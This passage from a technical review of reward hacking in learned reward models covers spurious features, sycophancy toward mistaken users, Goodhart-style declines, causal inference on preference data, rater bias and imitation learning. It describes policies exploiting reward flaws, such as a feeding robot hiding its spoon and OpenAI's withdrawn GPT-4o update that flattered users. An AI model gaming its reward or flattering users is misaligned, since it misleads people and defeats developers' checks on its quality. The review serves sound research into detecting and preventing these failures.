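When the learned reward is just $q$, good responses become 1.65 times as likely relative to bad ones, so their share rises from 50% to $1.65/2.65$, or 62%. The reward doesn't depend on tone, but 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones have a confident tone, so the share of confident responses rises from 50% to 57% as good responses replace bad ones. Someone who only counted features before and after training might conclude that the reward model favours a confident tone, although changing a response's tone would leave its score unchanged.

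The reward $q + 2s$ is seriously flawed because it weights tone twice as heavily as quality. If tone and quality are independent, 62% of responses are still good after optimisation, the same as with no bonus for tone, so optimisation here amplifies tone without exploiting it. This comparison holds $\beta$ fixed. The rise in tone accounts for nearly four-fifths of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a developer who allowed the same total divergence but rewarded only quality would get good responses 76% of the time.

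The same reward lowers quality when confident responses are usually bad ones. For a tone bonus of $w$ and an initial agreement rate of $a$, quality at first changes at the rate

$$\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(q,\, q + ws) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[1 + w(2a - 1)\big].$$

With $w = 2$, this is negative when $q$ and $s$ agree less than 25% of the time. Changing the tone alone doesn't affect the true reward in any row of the table. The outcomes differ because of the size of the bonus and how tone and quality occur together in the policy's own responses.

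The damage can also reverse. In the last row, the share of good responses returns to 50% at $\beta = 1$ and reaches 66% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the highest-scoring responses are both good and confident. If no response could be both, the share would fall to 38% at $\beta = 2$ and approach zero as $\beta$ did. The lasting harm from a spurious feature therefore depends partly on whether the policy has to give up quality to get it.

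As with best-of-n, a reward model can safely rely on a spurious feature if, on a given prompt, each score equals the average true reward of the starting policy's responses that receive it. The ideal optimised policy changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of responses that receive that score, so the average true reward rises by as much as the average learned reward.

This condition is hard to meet on every prompt. When a language model can't answer a question, its confident responses may be as wrong as its hesitant ones, but a reward model that has learned that confident answers are better on average will still score them higher. Optimisation compares responses to the same prompt, so a link between confidence and quality across prompts does not stop it from raising confidence without improving the answers.

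### Agreement with mistaken users

Agreement with the user is a more realistic example, and it probably causes the rater's label. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

A feature that a response either has or lacks becomes more common if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses with the feature than among those without it. Under weak optimisation, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average scores. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one in ten corrective responses scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average score, and if it starts at 50%, it rises to 55% at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 15%, contrary to what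 the average scores would predict, because the few high-scoring corrections now outweigh the agreeing responses.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average scores to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, agreement has the higher average score if and only if the log-odds of an agreeing response beating a corrective one are positive on average. Winning most comparisons is not enough, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 2% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but has a slightly lower average score.

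To find out how often public reward models favour agreement, they used factual questions from the SycophancyEval benchmark. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user asks "Are you sure?" after the language model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

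Each of the three reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On most prompts, then, the models scored correction higher, even though agreement may well sway raters in general. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may also have produced different styles, which would confound the measurement. They did not control for length or for how strongly positive the responses were.

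To test whether the gap predicted the effects of optimisation, they applied best-of-n to ordinary responses from a different language model. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. A version of this language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

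The best-of-n result is decent evidence that a developer can forecast from scores alone whether optimisation will raise or lower a feature, since the gap carried over from one model's instructed responses to another's ordinary ones. This was an easier test than forecasting exploitation in general, because the researchers used the same reward model to make the forecast and to select the responses, and had already decided which feature to watch.

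Knowing the feature would also allow a precise repair. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for agreeing and corrective responses, subtracting $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing response returns agreement to its starting rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected one among all policies that don't increase agreement. They did not test the repair in training. It would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

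### Leaving out a cause

A reward that contains no spurious features can still fail. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, so the true reward has weights $[1, 1, 1]$, but the robot's reward has weights $[1, 0, 0]$ and counts only the attic. A clean attic is a cause of the true reward, but the robot's reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

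They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Leaving out a cause doesn't always make a reward hackable. With weights $[1, 1, 0]$, any increase in the robot's reward gains the owner at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner never ends up worse off.

Training on a hackable reward can do harm, and the covariance between that reward and the owner's determines whether it does. Suppose the robot with weights $[1, 0, 0]$ starts by tossing a separate coin for each room. The covariance is then $+1/4$, and training helps. But if the robot only has time for either the attic or the other two rooms, and starts by choosing each option half the time, the covariance is $-1/4$ and training does harm from the beginning.

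Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when such trade-offs are unavoidable. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. User attention and interface space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

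Suppose the system starts with 1 for each rewarded attribute and 7 for each neglected one, for a true reward of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the true reward peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The learned reward is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so optimisation continues. Although the learned reward has no spurious features, optimisation ends with about 7.1 for each rewarded attribute and 0 for the others, which lowers the true reward to 14.1, below where it started.

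Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also show that the true reward can fall arbitrarily far if, roughly, raising any attribute eventually does more harm than good and at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough. Their model assumes that the agent optimises indefinitely with no KL penalty, so it describes the eventual outcome of optimisation rather than how far a particular training run will go.

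If the agent could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, gains in a correctly specified partial reward would be real gains. Holding them fixed is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. A second remedy is to update the reward as training proceeds, so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most.

The guarantee for causal predictors in the previous section relied on including all the direct causes. If the follower can change a missing cause, the relation between the remaining causes and the target changes too, so it is no longer invariant. In language models, the causes most likely to be missing are qualities that raters can't check. If raters never verify citations, their labels won't depend on whether the citations are real, and a policy can sacrifice citation accuracy to improve qualities that raters do notice.

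### Including a cause with the wrong weight or shape

A reward that includes every cause can also be hackable. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot's reward counts the rooms equally. Skalse and colleagues find that this pair of rewards is not hackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot's reward still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although together they are worth only 2.5 to the owner. Every feature in the robot's reward is causal and has the right sign, but the weights are too far from the true values.

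The shape of a relation can be wrong as well, as it was for the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head. For a worked case, suppose that an answer with $d$ details has a true reward of $10d - d^2$, which rises up to five details and then falls. Raters see only answers with up to three details, and the reward model learns a straight line that increases with $d$. If the number of details is spread symmetrically around its current average $\bar{d}$, then

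$$\text{Cov}(d,\, 10d - d^2) = \text{Var}(d)\,(10 - 2\bar{d}).$$

Training therefore improves the answers until they average five details, then makes them worse. The number of details is causal at both stages. Someone who sorted features by their effect on the answers in the training data would have marked it as safe.

An agent can also exploit a cause that is valuable only for what it leads to. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal. The learned reward is large for reaching the goal and small for being in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must stay in an ordinary state for a very long time before it can try again. It can therefore get a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state than by going on to the goal, even though that state was presumably rewarded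 because it leads to the goal.

These cases contradict the claim that exploited features are always spurious. They don't show how often reward models fail in these ways, because the researchers chose the rewards to demonstrate the failures.

### When the true reward turns down

General theory that does not refer to features explains why the true reward can start to fall as the learned one rises. Skalse and colleagues begin from the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. For any two reward functions, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, unless they always rank policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value. This holds when an agent may use any random policy. If it can choose only from a finite set of policies, some imperfect rewards are safe.

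*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive. That seems right, because almost every learned reward would count as hackable under it, including many that work well in practice.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically when optimising a learned reward can start to lower the true reward. They represent each policy as a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and steepest ascent moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward. If the policy starts inside the solid and the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The faces represent limits on what an agent can do at once, like the limited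 attention in the recommendation example.

A developer who knows an upper limit on the angle can stop training before any candidate for the true reward within that angle could fall. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training when even one candidate would fall, although most of the others would still be rising.

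In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. The decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. For an ideally optimised policy, the gold score peaks when its covariance with the learned score reaches zero. Two later papers help explain why neither a good test result nor a KL penalty rules out a decline.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough test error in a reward model guarantees low regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. It also proves that, for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. Suppose every response is worth 1 point and scores 1 point, except for one in 10,000, which is worth nothing but scores 6. The average error is only 0.0006 points, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the worthless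 response makes up 69% of the optimised policy's output, and the true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.31.

In that example, a stronger KL penalty would have helped. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty may fail if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that the fraction of starting responses scoring above $x$ is $x^{-2}$, and that the extreme scores are all errors. Consider a policy that behaves like the starting policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a response scoring above a million. Its average score rises by at least about 1,000. Because it rarely departs from the starting policy, its KL divergence is at most $0.001 \times \log(10^{12})$, or less than 0.03.

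As $x$ grows, the policy can score even higher at an even smaller divergence, so the penalty hardly restrains it, while the true reward barely changes. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty eventually increases the true reward. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so their result is more a warning about other possible rewards than a finding about those models.

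None of these results shows which feature an agent will exploit. The angle, tail and test error each describe the reward function as a whole, so a developer who knew all three would still not know whether to watch for flattery, length or mentions of goblins. The covariance applies to individual features, but someone has to choose which ones to measure. Experimenters who planted the flaw themselves know which to choose. Predicting whether amplifying a feature will cause harm also requires some measure of the true reward on the responses the policy will later produce.

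## Whether preference data can show which features are causal

The comparisons used to train a reward model give a developer one source of evidence about which features are causal before any policy is trained. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes these comparisons in causal terms, with a prompt and two responses as the treatment and the rater's pick as the outcome. The developer sees outcomes only for the treatments that raters received, but the reward model has to predict picks between responses that a policy has yet to write.

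If the developer assigns pairs to raters at random, any systematic difference in their picks must come from the text, but it remains unknown which feature of the text was responsible. When users rate answers to their own prompts, it is also uncertain whether such differences come from the text, because a user's interests affect both the prompt and the rating.

### Two rewards that fit the same comparisons

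Suppose one language model wrote every response in a dataset and gave each correct fact its own heading. One reward model scores a response by the number of correct facts, and another by the number of headings.

| Response A | Response B | Raters pick A | Prediction from facts | Prediction from headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 facts, 3 headings | 1 fact, 1 heading | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 facts, 2 headings | 1 fact, 1 heading | 73% | 73% | 73% |
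| 1 fact, 1 heading | 3 facts, 3 headings | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 fact, 3 headings | 2 facts, 1 heading | Never shown | 27% | 88% |

No number of additional comparisons like those in the first three rows would help to choose between the two rewards. Any weighted average of the two rewards fits those comparisons equally well. Under the fitting rule for weighted sums given earlier, each comparison changes both weights by the same amount, so if both start at zero, both end at one half. A policy can then earn half a point for every empty heading.

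Real correlations are seldom perfect, and a few responses with headings but no facts would show which of the two features causes the preference. But if such responses are rare, a reward model that scores them wrongly loses very little overall accuracy.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study this problem. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. Chen and colleagues let an algorithm choose which recordings to compare, favouring those expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and built a full ranking from the answers. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return over five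 runs was 17.7, against 8.7 for standard preference learning, mostly because the method learned the wrong goal less often. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong", and every method did badly on one of the six tasks. Choosing comparisons well can also help only if reaching the goal and still water don't always occur together in the recordings.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

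*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour. Exhaustiveness is a demanding condition because it requires the fourth row of the table as well as the first three.

Even exhaustive preference data can fit several rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the group gives the same result. For single responses, adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt does not change the optimised policy, so the scores' lack of a natural zero is harmless for policy optimisation.

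In tasks with many steps, a reward can change more than this without anyone being able to tell. One such change, called potential shaping, adds a term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The returns of two trajectories with the same start therefore shift by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

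If $\Phi$ is closeness to a target, $R'$ rewards a robot for approaching the target even where $R$ does not. Even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories from the same start could not show whether distance enters the reward. Potential shaping also leaves the best policies unchanged, so a developer who only wants a good policy does not need to know this. Confusing facts with headings is more serious because the two rewards are maximised by different responses.

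### Comparing environments

One way to get more from preference data is to keep track of where each comparison came from. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the invariance of a target's direct causes, described earlier, into a way of finding them. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of features and rejects those whose relation to the target differs between environments. It then reports only the features that belong to every surviving subset:

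$$S(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{S \text{ survives}} S.$$

The set of direct causes survives with high probability, so any feature common to all the surviving sets is a cause with high probability. If the sets "facts" and "facts and headings" both survive, the method reports only "facts". If the environments are too alike, the empty set also survives and the method reports nothing, which is unhelpful but avoids false claims. The method does not require knowing which variables differed between environments.

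In preference data, the environments could be subject areas or the language models that wrote the responses. If a second language model writes plain paragraphs, headings no longer predict the raters' picks as facts still do. Peters and colleagues assume that no intervention acts on the target, which here is the raters' choice. Raters must therefore judge by the same standard in every environment, and new rating guidelines would break the assumption. The developer also needs a list of measured features, and twenty features already give about a million subsets to test.

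In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues sought a method that could learn its own features from raw inputs such as pixels. Their motivating example is an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and then fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are in pasture, but 90% are in another's, the difference is a clue that pasture is not part of being a cow.

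A numerical example shows what they look for. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$. The noise in $X_1$ and in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while the noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 1. A regression that uses both features gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for a representation of the input on which one and the same predictor is the best possible in every environment. That search is hard to carry out, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a practical version:

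$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here, $\Phi$ is the learned predictor, $R^e$ is its average error in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down by the same factor would not reduce the error in any training environment.

### How invariance methods fail

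*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of invariant risk minimization checks much less than the full one. Its example has a target that is $+1$ or $-1$ and two clues to it. One clue is right 90% of the time in every environment. The other is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. In preference data, the steady clue could be a factual check and the changeable one could be length.

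| Method | Error in the two training environments | Error in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Ordinary training relies partly on the changeable clue, which raises its error in the test environment. The practical version does even worse there. Its predictions have a magnitude of 0.96 when the clues agree and 0.29 when they disagree, so it uses both clues. The penalty is still zero, because rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in either training environment. This condition is a linear equation in the changeable clue's error rate, so a predictor that meets it at two error rates meets it at all of them. Adding more environments of this kind would therefore not expose the problem.

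The full version of invariant risk minimization can also fail. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with invariant features and "environmental" features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. When the observed data are a linear function of these features, a linear version of the method finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, it relies on environmental features even with unlimited data from each environment. A predictor that uses only environmental features can then have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

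For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like an ordinary predictor in environments far enough from them. Its accuracy falls almost to zero if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label in those distant environments.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic, stating that IRM recovers the causal features when the environments are diverse enough. The two positions are compatible, but Fokoué's depends almost entirely on that condition. If style can vary in fifty independent ways, a developer with responses from six language models has far fewer environments than the linear result requires. A trained policy is also likely to be an environment far from those in the training data, since optimisation favours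 responses that were rare there.

Grouping the data by the spurious features themselves would make the environments more informative. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that labels for such features are often hard to get in preference data. A developer who had these labels would already know which features to suspect and could test them directly.

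### Editing and randomising responses

The direct test is to edit one feature of a response and ask raters to compare the two versions. In the example of facts and headings, someone could delete two headings from the response that has three facts. If only facts matter, raters will pick each version half the time. If only headings matter, they will pick the original 88% of the time. A few dozen comparisons would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

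The test assumes that the edit changes only the feature being tested, but some features are hard to separate. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer, and an editor who pads the less complete version to the same length may also make it duller. Someone must also name the feature in advance, whereas invariant causal prediction does not require anyone to name what differs between its environments.

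If raters compare the two versions in an edited pair, their choices measure what influences raters. A developer may instead label the versions equally good because only the style differs. This is a sensible use of the developer's knowledge, but the causal claim then comes from the developer, not from the preference data. Methods for training reward models on edited pairs, such as the one in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), usually have a language model write approximate versions of such edits.

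Randomising how the responses are written needs less editing. A developer could tell the language model to use headings on half the prompts, chosen at random, and compare all the responses with a fixed set of rivals. The instruction cannot depend on how hard the prompt is or how much the model knows about it. Suppose that 80% of responses have headings with the instruction and 30% without it, and that raters pick them 55% and 50% of the time. The instrumental-variable estimate divides one difference by the other:

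$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\text{Cov}(Z,D)} = \frac{0.55-0.50}{0.80-0.30} = 0.10.$$

Here $Z$ is the instruction, $D$ is whether the response has headings and $Y$ is whether it is picked. Headings raise the chance of being picked by an estimated ten percentage points, at least for responses whose format depended on the instruction. This estimate is correct only if the instruction affects picks through headings alone. If the instruction also makes the answers better organised, the estimate also includes the effect of better organisation.

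Fokoué suggests instead using randomly assigned response templates, meant to fix the format independently of the content, as an instrument for quality. But a template that changes only the format would not vary quality, so the denominator of the estimate would be close to zero. It would also influence raters through the format, which an instrument for quality must not do. Random templates are better suited to measuring how much raters care about format. An instrument that changes quality without changing how the answer looks is hard to think of. For example, giving the language model a reference book for some prompts would make its answers more accurate, but would probably also make them sound more confident.

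### When the raters cause the problem

All of these methods use the rater's pick as the target, but flattery can cause the pick without causing the true reward. If it does, flattery predicts picks on both medical and cooking questions, whichever language model wrote the answers, so invariant causal prediction keeps it. Raters also choose an answer edited to add a compliment over the original, and a randomised instruction to flatter has a positive effect on their picks. All three tests correctly identify flattery as a cause of the pick, but a policy can add flattery to almost any answer without increasing the true reward.

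The same holds for length and confidence when they sway raters more than they improve quality. Better causal inference can make the problem worse. A reward model fitted to mixed data might underrate flattery if the flattering answers in that data happened to be poor in other ways, whereas a model that recovered the true causes of the label would reward flattery in full.

There is some evidence that raters have such tastes. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. This finding came from existing preference data, so it depends on how well the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, whereas a result from randomised edits would not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) also cites work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which language they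 labelled toxic.

Their own hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of picking such an answer by $\delta$, the average shift is $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53% to 47% in favour of the validating answer. A reward model that fits this exactly scores that answer 0.12 points higher. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of that answer by only 1.27 with a KL penalty weight of 0.5, but by 3.3 with a weight of 0.1.

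Collecting more labels does not reduce the shift, because the shift is not random noise. It may also be hard to detect. With independent raters, it takes about 1,100 comparisons for a gap of three percentage points to equal two standard errors. But raters who share an employer and a workload are not independent. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The standard error is then about seven points, so a three-point gap could not be distinguished from sampling error.

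These numbers are stated assumptions. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among such raters, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking. But the arithmetic applies to any consistent bias, including a preference for agreement, which has better evidence.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which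 had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a randomised experiment that compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of users who have the old one. The test seemed to show that people liked the update. As far as anyone can tell they did, but what they liked in the short term was not what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

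OpenAI does not claim that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI does not report a training run that removed only the thumbs-up signal, or how often users gave a thumbs-up because an answer agreed with them. The case is consistent with a feature that causes the label without causing the true reward, but it cannot show how much of the harm such a feature explains.

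### Choosing raters with different weaknesses

If flattery passes every test because the raters all share a weakness for it, the developer can recruit raters who differ in that weakness. Some could be experts, have more time, or have sources for checking the answer. The developer could then spot features that hurried raters prefer but careful ones don't.

The idea is sound, but it needs more than invariance. Suppose that the log-odds of a pick depend on three features with these made-up weights:

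| Feature | Hurried lay raters | Experts with time and sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Flattery | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Clear structure | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A method that kept only the features with stable weights would keep clear structure and discard both flattery and correctness. Hurried raters can't check the facts, so correctness hardly affects their picks. To keep correctness, the developer has to look at which way its weight changes between hurried raters and experts, and assume that the experts are closer to the true reward. That assumption is often reasonable, but it doesn't come from the comparisons. Changing the raters also changes the equation that produces the label. Peters and colleagues exclude such changes, so their guarantee no longer applies.

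Using only the experts' labels would help, but flattery would still earn 0.3, and a policy could still add more of it. Any weakness that experts and lay raters shared equally would look like clear structure does in the table, so comparing the two groups would give no reason to suspect it.

The GPT-4o episode was an unplanned test of this idea. Expert testers and ordinary users disagreed about the same model, and the experts' unease proved the better guide. OpenAI has since said that it will give formal weight to such qualitative judgements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published days earlier, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which amounts to asking the same raters again after they have seen the consequences. Neither document compares how much agreement, length or confidence sways each group.

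Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would come closer to showing which features are causal. It would check whether a rater's preferences drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether raters who share working conditions drift together. They have published the plan without results, and testing their most direct prediction requires data that only the companies hold. Preference datasets open to outside researchers often have timestamps but no reliable rater identifiers, and usually no record of workload or breaks. Without such records, these researchers can't group the labels by the relevant weaknesses in raters' judgment.

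## Experiments with simulated robots and imitation learning

Simulated tasks let researchers check whether an exploited feature is causal or spurious. Research on confusion between the two began with imitation, where no reward is learned. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed, and acts on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, the light only comes on after the network brakes, so the network never starts to brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked has to predict braking from the pedestrians in view, and it drives well.

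### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave only some of them the expert's previous action as input. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks controlled the agent, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others, or never reached it. In Pong, they played worse despite having lower prediction error.

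Wang and colleagues had found something similar in a realistic driving simulator. Giving the network the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out data, but the distance the car drove fell from 269 to 145, and human interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues search over causal graphs. Each of $n$ state variables either causes the expert's action or doesn't, which gives $2^n$ possible graphs. They train one network with randomly chosen variables masked, so that it can act under any of these graphs. They then run it with different masks, record the total reward of each episode, and use regression to estimate how much each variable helps. In both control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In a second version, they instead ask the expert what to do in the states where the network's actions vary most between masks.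 This also worked in the control tasks, but not in the Atari games.

The more successful version relies on the true reward, which a developer with a reward model lacks. Recorded demonstrations alone were not enough. In one of the control tasks, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each variable revealed about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two real causes provided 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the spurious variable provided 0.027. Under a standard test, none of the three would count as a cause, because the previous state and action already determine the current state.

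In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which an episode starts, without querying the expert or knowing the reward. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never masks a true cause. The problem is easier still when the spurious feature is already known. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that this feature is the previous action, and can then correct for it using recordings alone.

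### Missing data or a hidden cause

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that causal confusion does not explain these failures. The network could observe everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden common cause. With unlimited data from every kind of situation and a flexible enough network, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy.

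They argue that the network makes its few errors in the situations that matter most, and that each error affects the inputs it receives next. If a driver switches pedals at one time step in fifty, a network that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time but never switches pedals.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, accept this criticism and study a case with a real hidden cause. A pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind has already pushed the craft off course, and it also affects the heading that the recording attributes to the pilot. In a simplified version, let $Z$ be the earlier position, $U$ the wind and $X = Z + U$ the current position, with $Z$ and $U$ independent and each of variance 1. The pilot steers back by half the distance, so the recorded heading is $Y = -0.5X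 + U$. An ordinary regression gives position a weight of

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{-0.5 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0,$$

so the imitator learns not to correct its course at all. The earlier position is unrelated to the new gust, so it can serve as an instrument. The estimate $\text{Cov}(Z,Y)/\text{Cov}(Z,X)$ then gives the correct weight of $-0.5$.

Swamy and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks. In two simulated walking tasks with added noise, their methods nearly matched the expert when they had enough data, and clearly outperformed behavioural cloning.

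This explanation means a developer should look for wrong weights on causal features as well as for spurious features. The brake light is a spurious feature, and masking it solves the problem. The quadcopter's position causes the pilot to steer, so a developer who sorted the features correctly would keep it, and the imitator would still fly badly because it had learned the wrong weight. More data would help with the problem Spencer and colleagues describe, but it would not correct the bias from the wind.

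### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien and colleagues looked for similar failures in learned rewards on three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), the robot that feeds a patient, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. To get good and bad behaviour, they replaced between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. For the largest dataset, they compared every pair among 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 preferences. They used the true reward to label the preferences. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

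| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

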